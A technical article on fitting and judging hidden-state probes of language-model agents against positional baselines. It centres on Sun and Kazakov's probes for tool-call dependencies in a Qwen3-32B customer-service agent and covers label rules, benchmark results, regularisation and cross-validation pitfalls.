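The shape of the features matters for the baseline because a linear probe can combine hill-shaped features into almost any function of position, including one that rises and then falls. If the probe gets only a single number, such as the token index, it can produce only a steady rise or fall.

### Why labels depend on position

Agents that handle similar requests tend to take similar steps in the same order. Sun and Kazakov label each pair of tool calls by whether a value from the earlier call's output reappears in the later call's arguments. Their customer-service tasks share a template. If most runs look up the user in call 1 and use the user's ID to look up an order in call 2, the pair (1, 2) is nearly always positive, and a classifier can predict the label from the two call numbers. The distance between the calls can also help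 predict the label, because an agent often fetches a piece of information shortly before using it.

Errors also tend to occur at typical positions. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong answers from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from many points in each trace, up to 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the correct answer. They defined the failing step as the first step from which the success rate stayed at or below 10% for the rest of the trace. Among traces that started out recoverable and became unrecoverable partway, the median failing step came 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

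This regularity was enough to match a trained probe. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that predicts step f × (L − 1), rounded, for a trace of L steps, where f is a single number fitted on other traces. With f = 0.75, the rule predicts step 30 for every trace of 41 steps. For the smaller model, they trained a transformer to identify the failing step from the activations of completed traces, and tested it on 2,289 held-out traces. In ten runs, this probe never beat the rule at predicting within two steps of the failing step. An average of five such probes did beat the rule under one of two training schemes, so the activations may contain information beyond length. The labels are also noisy, and for about half of the traces the vector stored for the final step came from an earlier step. The experiment therefore can't show that the activations lack this information, but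 without the rule, readers could not have known that length alone was enough to match the probe's score.

### The candidate features

| Feature | A label it may predict | Available during a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Step index i | Whether an agent has found a file yet | Yes |
| Second index j, for labels on pairs | Whether call j uses the result of call i | Yes |
| Distance j − i | Dependencies between neighbouring steps | Yes |
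| Token offset | Properties that depend on how much text came before | Yes |
| Count within a sentence or line | Whether a line break comes next | Yes |
| Total length n | Whether the run succeeds | No |
| Relative position i/n | Which step made a trace fail | No |

The baseline needs both the step index and the token offset, because the same step can begin at very different offsets. Step 5 may begin after 800 tokens in one run and after 20,000 in another, where a tool returned a long file. Task templates tie labels to steps, but the causal mask works on tokens, so the activations may track the token offset more closely than the step index. If the baseline contains only the step index and the label also depends on the amount of text, the joint probe can outperform the baseline by reading the token offset from the activations. For labels on pairs of steps, the baseline needs the token offset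 of each step.

Some entries in the table add nothing to a linear probe. A weighted sum of i, j and j − i can be rewritten as

w₁i + w₂j + w₃(j − i) = (w₁ − w₃)i + (w₂ + w₃)j

so a logistic regression that has i and j already has the raw distance. The number of steps remaining, n − i, is redundant in the same way once i and n are in the baseline. Relative position is not redundant, because no weighted sum of i and n equals i/n. Sun and Kazakov's baseline of i, j, j − i, n and j/n therefore gives a linear probe four independent numbers. Distance becomes useful to such a probe once the researcher transforms it, for example into a feature that is 1 for neighbouring steps and 0 otherwise.

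### Why raw numbers make a weak baseline

Take 100 invented traces of ten steps, each with one failing step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that fail at this step | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 8 |

The label is positive for the failing step and negative for the other nine. Logistic regression on the raw step number gives a score that rises with each step, so it ranks step 10 highest, although five earlier steps fail more often. Its AUROC is 0.64. With a separate 0/1 feature for each step, the regression can rank the steps by how often they fail, and the AUROC is 0.69.

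If the activations encode the step number in hill-shaped features and nothing else useful, a joint probe could also reach 0.69. Its conditional contribution over the raw baseline would then be +0.05, all of it from position. Subhnil and colleagues set a margin of about this size in advance as the smallest AUROC gain they would count as use of the hidden states.

The 0/1 features are called one-hot bins. Ruscio and colleagues used them for offsets, with one free parameter for every distinct distance between tokens. They warn that a baseline linear in the offset fits badly and makes variation due to the offset look like an effect of absolute position. When a feature has many values, each bin can cover a range. Baldwin and Newkirk had some sentences of more than 100 words, so they grouped word positions by quantile to put a similar number of examples in each group. They used these groups as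 labels, but the method works equally well for a baseline feature. Splines are an alternative for long ranges such as token offsets. A spline joins a few polynomial pieces into a smooth curve, so it can rise and fall without a separate parameter for every stretch of the text.

When labels apply to pairs of calls, the baseline may need interactions between their positions. Suppose call 4 usually depends on call 1 and not on call 3, while call 5 usually depends on call 3 and not on call 1. With separate bins for the earlier call i and the later call j, the probe's score is a(i) + b(j). The first pattern requires a(1) to be larger than a(3), and the second requires the opposite, so no choice of weights fits both. Using one bin for each pair (i, j) can fit both patterns. Ten calls make 45 pairs, which is manageable if there are enough runs.

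Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, find such thresholds and combinations automatically. Subhnil and colleagues used them to predict whether a trace's final answer is correct from eleven features of its text, some of them positional, such as the number and length of sentences and the place where the final answer appears. The trees reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, against 0.81 for the probe on activations. Logistic regression on the same features did worse than the trees, so a comparison with it alone would have overstated the probe's advantage. Adding the probe's score to the trees' features raised their AUROC. This is closer to a conditional test than comparing the probe with the trees.

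Making the baseline more flexible can also make it worse. A bin with few training examples gets an unreliable weight, which lowers the baseline's held-out score and makes the activations look more useful than they are. A sensible approach is to add bins, splines and interactions as long as they improve the baseline's score on validation trajectories, and to choose the final features before training the joint probe.

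### Total length and information from the future

The total length of a run, n, isn't known until the run ends. Suppose a coding agent stops as soon as its tests pass and gives up after 30 steps. All runs shorter than 30 steps are then successes, and nearly all 30-step runs are failures. If the label is whether the run will succeed, n alone gives an AUROC close to 1, even for examples from step 3. A researcher who puts n in the baseline will find a conditional contribution near zero, however well the activations at step 3 predict failure.

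This is the wrong comparison for a monitor that has to raise an alarm during the run. The baseline should contain only what is available at step 3, such as the step index, the token offset and the lengths of the steps so far. It should also exclude relative position, because n can be calculated from i and i/n.

A retrospective test is different because someone locating the error in a finished trace has the whole trace and therefore knows its length, n. In Subhnil and colleagues' experiment, the probe received the activations of every step of a completed trace, so it also had access to the length, and the length rule was a fair comparison. Leaving n out of the baseline in such a test would let the joint probe improve on the baseline simply by using the activations to detect where the trace ends. If every activation comes from the last token of a trace, there is no need to decide whether to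 include n, because that token's index already gives the length.

The two kinds of test can give different results on the same data. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues' probes predicted which tenth of a reasoning trace a token came from. Relative position completely determines that label, so if the baseline included i/n in suitable bins, the conditional contribution would be zero by construction. If the baseline included only the token offset, a positive contribution would mean that the activations contain information about how long the trace will be. That information would be useful to a monitor, but a test with the retrospective baseline would miss it.

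### When position is part of the property

Controlling for position can also remove the signal the researcher was looking for. In the invented example of a coding agent searching for the file with the bug, some runs found the file at step 3 and others not until step 9. This variation lets the test separate finding the file from reaching a late step. If a template instead led every run to open the file at step 6, the step number would determine the label. The V-entropy given B would then be zero, so the conditional contribution would have to be zero even if the activations clearly encoded that the file had been opened.

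Sun and Kazakov came close to this situation on a benchmark in which the model writes its whole plan at once and the order of the calls nearly reveals the dependencies. The activations added no detectable information beyond position there, although a probe on the activations alone reached an AUROC of about 0.89. This result doesn't show whether the activations encode the dependencies or only the order of the calls.

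Run length can be partly a consequence of the property being probed. For example, an agent that has lost track of its task may take more steps as a result. If the label is whether the agent has lost track, including run length in the baseline would discount some of what a probe legitimately detects. When tasks share a template, by contrast, position predicts the label only because the tasks are alike, and the connection may not hold on a new set of tasks.

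The AUROC figures look the same whether position is a shortcut or part of how the property develops, so the researcher has to decide which it is from knowledge of the task. Using tasks in which the agent finds the buggy file at different steps, early in some searches and late in others, helps more than weakening the baseline, because it leaves variation that the step number cannot explain and the activations could.

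## What did the test show for an agent's tool calls?

In May 2026, Sun and Kazakov applied conditional probing to pairs of tool calls from the same run. Their probe predicts whether the earlier call's output supplied an argument of the later one. The position baseline, which used only the call numbers and the length of the run, had an AUROC of 0.792. Adding the activations raised it to 0.869.

### The agent and its runs

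The agent is Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, working as a customer-service assistant for a simulated shop. Its tasks come from the retail part of the τ-bench benchmark. *τ-bench* (2024) lists fifteen retail tools: six look up users, orders and products, seven change the shop's records, one does arithmetic, and one transfers the customer to a human.

The retail policy, reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), limits the order in which the agent can use these tools. The agent must first find the customer's user ID, even if the customer has already given it. It may make only one tool call at a time. Before it cancels, returns or changes anything, it must describe the action and get the customer's explicit agreement. Lookups therefore come earlier than changes. Sun and Kazakov describe the usual sequence as finding the user, getting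 the order, and then modifying or cancelling it. They treat the baseline's 0.792 as a measure of how regular this sequence is.

The model attempted 120 tasks, and the test used the 105 runs with at least two tool calls. Each pair of calls in a run is one example, so a run of n calls supplies n(n − 1)/2 examples. A run of three calls supplies 3 and a run of twelve supplies 66, which gives long runs much more influence on the score. Of the 1,129 pairs, 286 are positive and 843 are negative. The model completed only 15 of the 120 tasks, so most of the data comes from failed runs.

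### How the labels define a dependency

Sun and Kazakov label a pair positive if at least four consecutive characters of the earlier call's output reappear exactly in the later call's arguments. A run printed in *LifeMem* (2026), a paper about agents that reuse past experience, shows what this rule does. The customer gives a name, a postcode and the order number #W6067464, and asks to return two items. The agent makes three calls:

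1. It looks up the user by name and postcode and gets the ID omar_anderson_3203.
2. It looks up the order by its number and gets the order's details, which include the number itself.
3. It requests the return, using the order number, two item numbers and a payment method.

The user ID shares no four consecutive characters with the arguments of call 2 or call 3, so the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3) are negative. The order number appears in both the output of call 2 and the arguments of call 3, so (2, 3) is positive.

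The rule misses the dependency between calls 1 and 2. The policy didn't allow the agent to make call 2 before call 1, but (1, 2) is still negative because no value passed between them. Sun and Kazakov acknowledge that their labels record only the reuse of a value, so they miss cases where the agent makes a call because of an earlier result or transforms a value before using it.

The rule can also credit a call with information that came from elsewhere. The customer supplied the order number, and call 2 repeated it. Call 3 also needed item numbers that the customer hadn't given, so this run probably has a real dependency as well. But if the customer had asked to cancel the whole order, the repeated number might have been the only match.

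Field names are another problem because the rule searches the full text of the later call's arguments, including names such as "order_id". An order lookup returns the same field name, so the rule, taken literally, would link it to a later lookup of a different order. Only a quarter of the pairs are positive, which suggests that the code ignores field names, but the published specification doesn't mention this.

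### The result for direct dependencies

The second activation vector comes from the end of the later call. By then the model has written that call's arguments, so the probe detects a dependency that is already in the text. The baseline uses i, j, j − i, n and j/n, where i and j are the two call numbers and n is the total number of calls. Including n is fair because the test is retrospective.

| Probe | AUROC |
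|---|---|
| Positional baseline | 0.792 |
| Activations alone | 0.869 |
| Joint probe | 0.869 |

The conditional contribution is +0.0775, with a 95% interval from +0.032 to +0.127. Pairing each of the 286 positives with each of the 843 negatives gives 241,098 comparisons. The baseline gets about 50,100 of them wrong and the joint probe about 31,600, counting each tie as half an error, so adding the activations removes 37% of the baseline's ranking errors. The interval is wide, and its ends correspond to removing about 15% and 61% of the baseline's errors.

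Sun and Kazakov trained a small neural network on the same five numbers to check whether using raw numbers had made the baseline too weak. The network reached 0.781, slightly below the linear baseline. This makes it less likely that the linear baseline missed a curve or interaction, though a network trained on so few examples might also miss one. They don't report a baseline with a separate bin for each pair of call numbers, which would test this more directly. When they added tool names to the baseline, the probe still contributed, but less.

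Sun and Kazakov also converted the probe's outputs into a graph for each run, with an arrow wherever the output exceeded a threshold. The decoded graph typically differed from the true one by one arrow and from a scrambled version of the true graph by two. This difference had a Cohen's d (the average change divided by its standard deviation) of 0.84. When they replaced the true graph with one from a different task, d was only 0.19. The decoded graphs fit other tasks nearly as well as their own, which they attribute to the tasks' shared template. They chose the threshold on the same data they evaluated, so the typical error of one arrow is probably optimistic.

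### Dependencies that pass through other calls

Suppose call 1 finds a user's ID, call 2 uses the ID to fetch the account, and call 3 uses an order number listed in the account. No value passes directly from call 1 to call 3, but call 3 depends on call 1 through call 2. Sun and Kazakov trained a second set of probes to detect such multi-hop dependencies. A pair of calls is positive if they are connected by a chain of dependencies but not by a direct one. All other pairs are negative, including those with a direct dependency. This leaves 103 positive pairs.

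The positional baseline reached an AUROC of 0.823 on this task, while the activations alone and the joint probe both reached 0.986. Adding the activations to the baseline therefore gained 0.163 (interval 0.106 to 0.222), more than twice the gain for direct dependencies, and removed about 92% of the baseline's errors. The AUROC rose with the length of the chain, from 0.974 for two steps to 0.995 for three or more.

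The test doesn't show that the model represents indirect dependencies more clearly than direct ones. The two tasks have different negatives, and Sun and Kazakov suggest that the multi-hop negatives may be easier to separate from the positives. A multi-hop pair also requires at least three calls, and longer runs can contain many more such pairs, so a few long runs may contain most of the 103. The paper doesn't report how the pairs are distributed across runs. If they are concentrated in a few, a probe can gain a good deal by recognizing runs that contain chains, without identifying the right pairs within them. The baseline includes run length, which should remove part of this advantage.

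Probes on single layers could read the dependencies from layer 14 to the last, scoring between 0.855 and 0.875 for direct dependencies and between 0.971 and 0.986 for multi-hop ones. These probes used activations alone, so their scores don't measure how much each layer adds to position.

### Repeating the multi-hop test

Sun and Kazakov repeated the experiment with two more random seeds. Across all three seeds, the multi-hop gains were +0.163, +0.155 and +0.147, averaging +0.155. The positional baseline ranged from 0.808 to 0.835, so the runs differed noticeably. But all three used the same pool of tasks, so their close agreement is little evidence of how the gain would vary on new tasks. The interval from resampling trajectories is a better guide to that, and it is much wider than the spread between seeds.

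Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from a different family, gave a similar result. Its activations alone reached 0.967, compared with 0.832 for position, and the reported gain is 0.134.

The result for direct dependencies has less support. Probes on activations alone averaged 0.889 over the three Qwen seeds and reached 0.912 for Llama, but Sun and Kazakov don't report the matching positional baselines. The gain of 0.0775 therefore comes from one seed of one model.

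They then moved to other benchmarks, expecting the gain to shrink as call order became a better predictor of the dependencies. ToolHop asks questions whose answers require several tools in sequence, and the agent was free to choose its calls. On ComplexFuncBench, the researchers fed the model the benchmark's reference runs, so it didn't choose the calls itself. On TaskBench, the model writes a whole plan at once without seeing any tool's output. These are the published multi-hop results, with the difference between the two AUROC columns added at the end:

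| Benchmark | Tasks | Position alone | Activations alone | Reported gain | Difference between columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 105 | 0.79 | 0.977 | +0.155 | +0.187 |
| ToolHop | 994 | 0.805 | 0.966 | +0.161 | +0.161 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 400 | 0.872 | 0.943 | +0.060 | +0.071 |
| TaskBench | 200 | 0.891 | 0.888 | −0.020 | −0.003 |

The pattern roughly matches Sun and Kazakov's prediction. ToolHop and ComplexFuncBench have many more tasks than τ-bench retail, and the intervals for both gains are well above zero (+0.142 to +0.182 and +0.049 to +0.071).

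Two more benchmarks contributed little to the multi-hop question because they had fewer multi-hop pairs than the minimum of 30 that Sun and Kazakov had set in advance. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard had one multi-hop pair among 4,525. The telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a related customer-service benchmark, gave a gain of +0.269 but had only nine multi-hop pairs.

Each benchmark had its own probe, so the results show that a linear probe can find multi-hop dependencies in several settings, but not that the same weights would work in all of them. The one transfer test applied the retail probe to τ-bench's airline tasks without retraining. The probe scored 0.668, but the interval was wide, from 0.272 to 0.903, because there were only 14 positive pairs. That range is compatible with anything from complete failure to excellent transfer.

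### Why the TaskBench result is not a conditional result

Each gain in the benchmark table is the score for activations alone minus the score for position. This is a baselined difference, although Sun and Kazakov call it a conditional contribution.

The conditional contribution equals the baselined difference when the joint probe and the probe on activations alone have the same score. In the original retail run, both probes scored 0.986 on the multi-hop task, so both measures are +0.163. The paper gives no joint scores for the other two seeds, Llama or the other benchmarks.

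Sun and Kazakov infer from the equal scores that the retail activations already contain all the useful positional information. But the penalty on the probe's weights may also have kept it from making much use of five extra inputs alongside 10,240 activation values. Those five inputs could still change the score on a benchmark where position is a stronger predictor.

Using the baselined difference in place of the conditional contribution probably does little harm to the positive results. The guarantee that the conditional contribution is at least as large doesn't extend to AUROC, but a joint probe will rarely rank examples much worse than a probe with only the activations. The gains for ToolHop and ComplexFuncBench are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

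The substitution matters a great deal for TaskBench. Sun and Kazakov report −0.020, with an interval from −0.047 to +0.007, and conclude that the contribution vanishes, but their result shows only that activations alone do about as well as position alone. If a joint probe trained on both scored 0.92, the contribution would be about +0.03, with the two published scores unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing for cases like this.

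The two measures probably differ here because the baseline includes the total number of calls, and a token partway through a plan can't attend to later calls. A probe on activations alone therefore lacks that number unless the model has predicted it, while a joint probe receives it directly. It is still unknown whether the activations add anything to position on TaskBench, but training one more probe on the existing data would answer this.

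TaskBench's labels don't depend on matching characters, because the benchmark supplies the dependencies. *TaskBench* (2023) represents them as a graph of tools in which an edge means that one tool depends on another, and notes that dependencies between sub-tasks may concern timing as well as resources. The activations alone reached 0.894 for direct dependencies on these labels, and Sun and Kazakov take this as evidence that their findings don't come from the substring rule. The score does show that the activations predict dependencies defined in another way. But they give no positional baseline for direct dependencies on TaskBench, so it doesn't show that the activations predict these dependencies better than position does.

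### The retail baseline and the correlation

In three of the four rows of the benchmark table, the reported gain is not the difference between the two AUROC columns. The retail row lists the baseline for direct dependencies (0.79), but its gain is for multi-hop ones. The multi-hop baseline averages 0.822 over the three seeds, and 0.977 − 0.822 gives the reported +0.155. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancies for ComplexFuncBench (0.011) and TaskBench (0.017), but they don't change the sign of either result.

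Sun and Kazakov also report a rank correlation of −0.80 between the positional baseline and the gain over these four benchmarks. They call it a tendency, not a law, and say that the evidence lies in the individual benchmark results. Using the correct retail baseline swaps τ-bench retail and ToolHop in the ranking and changes the correlation to −1.00, but their caution is still justified because even a perfect correlation is weak evidence with only four benchmarks. Two of the 24 possible orders give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative, so the two-sided p-value would be 2/24, or about 0.08.

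A more basic problem is that the gain contains the baseline. If x is the score for position and y the score for activations alone, the correlation compares x with y − x. A benchmark with a high x will tend to have a low y − x for arithmetical reasons. If x and y are unrelated and both have variance σ², then

corr(x, y − x) = −σ² / (σ × √2 σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71.

Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, describe this effect, known as mathematical coupling, in brain stimulation studies, where researchers often correlate people's performance before stimulation with the change afterwards. When they simulated 50 pairs of unrelated random numbers, the correlation between the baseline and the change was −0.67.

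One remedy they review is to correlate the change with the average of the two scores instead of the baseline. For the four benchmarks, with the corrected retail figure, this gives a rank correlation of −0.40. The correlation is still negative, but four benchmarks are too few to establish a trend of that size. Besides the predictability of their call order, the benchmarks also differ in how the researchers collected the activations, and TaskBench has its own kind of label.

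### Does the probe depend on the values themselves?

Because the labels come from repeated text, a probe might respond to particular ID numbers rather than to the relation between the calls. Sun and Kazakov tested this by changing one ID in a tool's output and rerunning the agent from that point. The decoded graphs were about as far from the true graphs as before (d = 0.06). When they instead replaced one tool's output with an empty result, they report d = 0.87. They conclude that the probe responds to the structure of the dependencies rather than to the values.

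The 0.06 describes how much the distance between the decoded graph and the true graph changed, while the 0.87 describes how far the decoded graph moved from the one decoded before the intervention. On the first measure, emptying the output gave a d of 0.00, so the contrast disappears. The second measure can't be negative, and an agent that samples its text at random will often make different calls when it runs again, even without an intervention. The retail experiment needed to use the same measure for both interventions to support its conclusion.

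The swap also had few chances to have an effect, because later calls would have used only 32 of the 120 altered IDs. A second experiment, on ComplexFuncBench, avoids the problem of reruns by keeping the agent's calls fixed. The reported d in that experiment was 0.02 for a changed value and 0.70 for an emptied output, which is better support for the claim.

### A stricter rule for the labels

Sun and Kazakov also relabelled the retail pairs by matching complete IDs instead of searching for shared characters. Under this rule, a pair is positive only if a complete value from an ID field in the earlier call's output, or an ID returned on its own, reappears in an ID field of the later call's arguments. An accidental overlap between two addresses or product names no longer counts.

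Under these labels the positional baseline fell to 0.658 and the probe with activations reached 0.947. The conditional contribution was +0.289 (interval +0.265 to +0.315). Sun and Kazakov's explanation is that call order predicts the movement of IDs less well than it predicts overlapping text. If so, some of the original baseline's success came from predicting accidental overlaps, which occur at regular places in the template. But the stricter rule doesn't solve the problem of repeated information. In the run where the customer supplied the order number, the number appears in an ID field of both the lookup's output and the return request, so the pair would still be labeled positive.

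The published counts don't support attributing the rise from +0.0775 to +0.289 to cleaner labels, because they disagree on how many positive pairs the substring rule produces. The main text gives 286, while the appendix that introduces the stricter rule gives 414. The appendix describes the 312 positive pairs under the stricter rule as a subset of those 414, but 312 pairs can't be a subset of 286. Each set of figures is internally consistent, since 286 and 843 add up to 1,129, and 312 is 75.4% of 414, the share that the appendix reports.

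At least 128 of the 1,129 pairs must therefore have had different labels in the two analyses, although both supposedly used the same substring rule. The appendix doesn't report a contribution for the 414-pair version, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from the stricter rule and how much from the unexplained change in the original labels. Both contributions are positive, with intervals that exclude zero, so there is some gain whichever count is right, but its size depends on the count. No revised version of the paper appears to have come out by early October 2026, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

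## How should the two probes be fitted so that the comparison is fair?

With unlimited data, the joint probe's log loss couldn't be higher than the baseline's, but it can be with 1,129 pairs of tool calls, because the joint probe has thousands of extra weights to estimate from the same examples. The difference between the two scores then reflects both the information the activations add and the error from estimating those extra weights.

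Hewitt and colleagues set this problem aside, writing that they are "not concerned with sample efficiency". Their baseline and representation were also vectors of the same size, whereas Sun and Kazakov use 5 positional numbers and 10,240 activation values.

### The procedure

1. Divide the trajectories into folds and use the same folds for both probes. If several trajectories attempt the same task, keep them together.
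2. Set one fold aside. From the remaining trajectories, calculate everything that prepares the inputs, such as the means and standard deviations for rescaling and the edges of the positional bins. Apply the results unchanged to the held-out fold.
3. Choose each probe's penalty separately, using a second, inner set of folds within the training trajectories.
4. Refit each probe on all the training trajectories with its chosen penalty, and predict every held-out example with both probes.
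5. Repeat for every fold. Store one row per example, with its trajectory, fold, label and two predictions, and calculate both scores from the same rows.

Step 2 covers any selection of inputs as well as rescaling. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) describes how earlier researchers chose genes using the whole dataset and then cross-validated only the classifier. Their scores were too high because the test samples had influenced the choice of genes. Choosing the best layer or the most predictive activation entries on the full dataset would inflate a probe's score in the same way. This would favour the joint probe, because the baseline has no layers to choose from.

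Step 5 matters when some examples lack activations, perhaps because long runs exceeded the memory limit. If the joint probe skips those examples and the baseline doesn't, the two AUROCs are computed over different sets of pairs.

Sun and Kazakov skipped step 3. They fixed the penalty at one value, which avoids any leak from tuning, and they list no separate value for the positional baseline. The same penalty can constrain one probe more than the other.

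### Five inputs against 10,240

Their probes come from scikit-learn, a Python library, whose logistic regression minimizes

½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × (sum of the examples' log losses)

A smaller C means a stronger penalty, and Sun and Kazakov use C = 0.01. At the minimum the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. Leaving class weights aside, and using natural logarithms, this gives the weight on input k as

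w_k = C × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢₖ

where the sum runs over the training examples, yᵢ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, pᵢ is the predicted probability, and xᵢₖ is the example's value on input k. Each weight is built from the probe's remaining errors on its training data.

Each training example therefore shifts its own log-odds by C × (y − p) × (its squared length), and after rescaling, the squared length is about equal to the number of inputs. With C = 0.01, the shift is about 102 × (y − p) for the joint probe, which is enough by itself to bring a positive example to p = 0.97. For the baseline it is 0.05 × (y − p), which has almost no effect. So the joint probe can come close to memorizing its training examples, while the baseline can't memorize any. The difference is less extreme than this calculation suggests because real examples resemble each other.

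Once the activation inputs fit the training labels, the errors (y − p) are small, so the formula makes the positional weights small too. This happens whether the fit comes from real information or from memorizing chance patterns in thousands of inputs.

An invented example illustrates the possible damage. There are 1,000 training examples, half of them positive, with labels coded +1 and −1. One positional input, also +1 or −1, matches the label 90% of the time, so position alone has an AUROC of 0.90. The probe is a ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared weights and has a closed-form solution. With λ = 100, the weight on position is 800 / (1,000 + 100) = 0.73.

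Adding 10,000 inputs of independent noise with the same spread acts roughly like adding 10,000 to the denominator, so the weight on position falls to about 800 / 11,100 = 0.07. The smaller weight alone wouldn't change the ranking, but the noise inputs also have weights. On a new example, they add a random amount to the score with a standard deviation of about 0.3, four times the weight on position. The joint probe's AUROC is about 0.61, so the estimated conditional contribution is −0.29, although the population value is zero.

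Activations should do less harm than this. Their entries are correlated, so they behave like fewer noise inputs, and they usually carry some positional information.

### The random-weights control

Sun and Kazakov ran a control that seems to show this drawback. They gave the Qwen3-32B architecture random weights, passed the text of the same 105 runs through it, and collected activations at the same tokens.

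| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position alone | 0.792 |
| Random-weights activations alone | 0.755 |
| Random-weights activations and position | 0.738 |
| Trained activations alone | 0.869 |
| Trained activations and position | 0.869 |

The random-weights activations still reflect the text and the position, because even an untrained model has distinct token embeddings and a causal mask. But their conditional contribution is −0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.101 to −0.007.

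The interval excludes zero, which means that this way of fitting made worse use of the five positional numbers when the activations were included. The joint probe still had those numbers, so the activations can't have taken information away. A probe on the five numbers alone scores 0.792, yet adding them to the random-weights activations didn't raise the score. It fell by 0.017, which may be chance or a difference between runs.

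From these figures Sun and Kazakov calculate a "training-attributable" gap of 0.131 by subtracting the random model's contribution (−0.053) from the trained model's (0.0775). The positional baseline cancels out, so the gap is the difference between the two probes' scores, 0.869 − 0.738. If a better fitting method had let the random-weights probe match the positional baseline of 0.792, and the trained probe had stayed at 0.869, the gap would have been 0.077. On that assumption, about 40% of the reported gap comes from the fitting. The share could be larger, because random-weights activations reflect which words are in the text and so might add something to position once the probe is fitted well. A decoder that used word overlap, tool names and position reached 0.830.

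The published figures don't show how much of the 0.131 is an effect of the penalty. The trained probe has just as many inputs, so the penalty may lower its score by a similar amount. If the two reductions were equal, subtracting one contribution from the other would cancel them, and 0.131 would be the better figure. But the trained probe's reduction may be smaller, because position made no difference to its score, so being unable to use those five position inputs may have lowered it little. The control does show that the architecture and the text are not enough to produce 0.869 under this procedure. The plainest comparison for this purpose is between the two sets of activations alone, 0.869 against 0.755.

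Sun and Kazakov note the same ambiguity in another of their results. Adding the word-overlap and tool-name features to the trained activations gained only 0.001, which they say may be because the activations already contain that information or because the penalty kept the probe from using it.

### Letting the joint probe fall back on position

The population guarantee rests on the joint probe's ability to ignore the activations. Fitting methods can make that option easy to reach in practice.

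The most direct change is to penalize the two groups of inputs separately. The usual ridge penalty, as *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* gives it, is a single λ times the sum of all the squared coefficients. With two penalties it becomes

λ_B × (sum of squared positional weights) + λ_R × (sum of squared activation weights)

and the researcher tunes both in the inner folds. If the range for λ_R extends high enough, it includes probes whose activation weights are practically zero, and these are the baseline. Software that allows only one penalty can do the same job. Multiplying the rescaled positional inputs by 10 means that the probe needs weights only a tenth as large, which cuts the penalty on them by a factor of 100.

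Another method keeps the baseline's prediction intact. The researcher fits the baseline first and takes its log-odds, s_B = log(p / (1 − p)), for each example. The joint probe then has the form

log-odds = s_B + w_R·R + c

Statisticians call s_B an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. The penalty applies only to w_R, so it can't shrink the effect of position. Both fits need the same class weights, or s_B will be on the wrong scale. If the baseline uses only five positional numbers, its training predictions will work as offsets. A baseline with a bin for every pair of calls may overfit and leave too little for the activations to explain, so its offsets for the training examples should come from inner folds. The offset also keeps the weights on position from changing when the activations are added, which can make the activations' contribution look too small. Including the positional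 inputs a second time, with a light penalty, lets those weights adjust.

Stacking reduces the problem to two inputs. The researcher trains one probe on position and one on the activations, then fits a small logistic regression to their log-odds:

log-odds = a·s_B + b·s_R + c

The weights a and b must be fitted to predictions on inner held-out folds. A probe with 10,240 inputs predicts its own training examples almost perfectly, so a regression fitted to those predictions would rely on s_R and ignore position. Subhnil and colleagues did something close to stacking when they gave their activation probe's score to a set of decision trees along with text features. A weakness of stacking is that the activation probe learns to predict the whole label rather than the part that position leaves unexplained. If the activations' extra information is much weaker than their positional information, s_R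 may contain little of it.

A researcher can also shrink R before fitting either probe. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training activations vary most, and the probe might receive R's coordinates along the first 50 of these instead of its 10,240 entries. This removes most of the probe's capacity to memorize, but it can also discard a property that lies along a direction of low variance. The number of components is another setting to tune in the inner folds.

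None of these methods guarantees a non-negative estimate, because the tuning is uncertain. The simulation study *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models especially when sample size was small* chose λ by five-fold cross-validation and, for ridge regression, also tried the median λ over 200 bootstrap samples. For probes, the bootstrap would have to resample whole trajectories.

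A noise-features control measures how much fitting the extra inputs still hurts the estimate. It replaces each example's activation vector with one from a randomly chosen other example and repeats the whole procedure. This keeps the number of inputs and the correlations between them, but breaks their connection with the label and the position. The population contribution is now zero, so a consistently negative estimate over many shuffles is the loss from fitting. If the shuffled vectors give −0.05, a result of −0.02 for the real ones is no evidence that they lack information. Adding 0.05 to the real result would go too far, though, since a probe with something useful to learn may lose less to noise. A random-weights model can't replace this control, because its activations still carry position and word identity.

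### Why pooled scores can fall below chance

After five-fold cross-validation, every example has a prediction, but the predictions come from five different probes. The researcher can calculate an AUROC within each fold and average the five, or pool all the predictions and calculate one. Leaving out one trajectory at a time usually requires pooling, because a trajectory with two tool calls supplies only one pair, and an AUROC can't be calculated from one pair. Sun and Kazakov pool the predictions of 105 probes.

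Pooling assumes that a score of 0.6 means the same thing from every probe. This assumption can fail badly. One example is leave-one-out cross-validation on five positives and five negatives, using a model that ignores its inputs and predicts the share of positives in its training data.

| Held-out example | Positives left | Negatives left | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 4 | 5 | 4/9 |
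| A negative | 5 | 4 | 5/9 |

Every positive scores 4/9 and every negative scores 5/9, so the negative scores higher in all 25 positive-negative pairs and the pooled AUROC is 0. It should be 0.5, because the model has no information about any example.

Parker and colleagues trace the problem to a classifier's log-odds, which have one term that depends on the example's inputs and another that depends on the class proportions in the training data. When a held-out fold has more positives than average, the training data has fewer, so the second term lowers that fold's scores. If the inputs are informative, the first term dominates and the bias is small, but otherwise the second term decides the ranking. In simulations with random data and ten folds, pooled AUROCs could fall below 0.3. Computing the AUROC within each fold and then averaging removed the bias.

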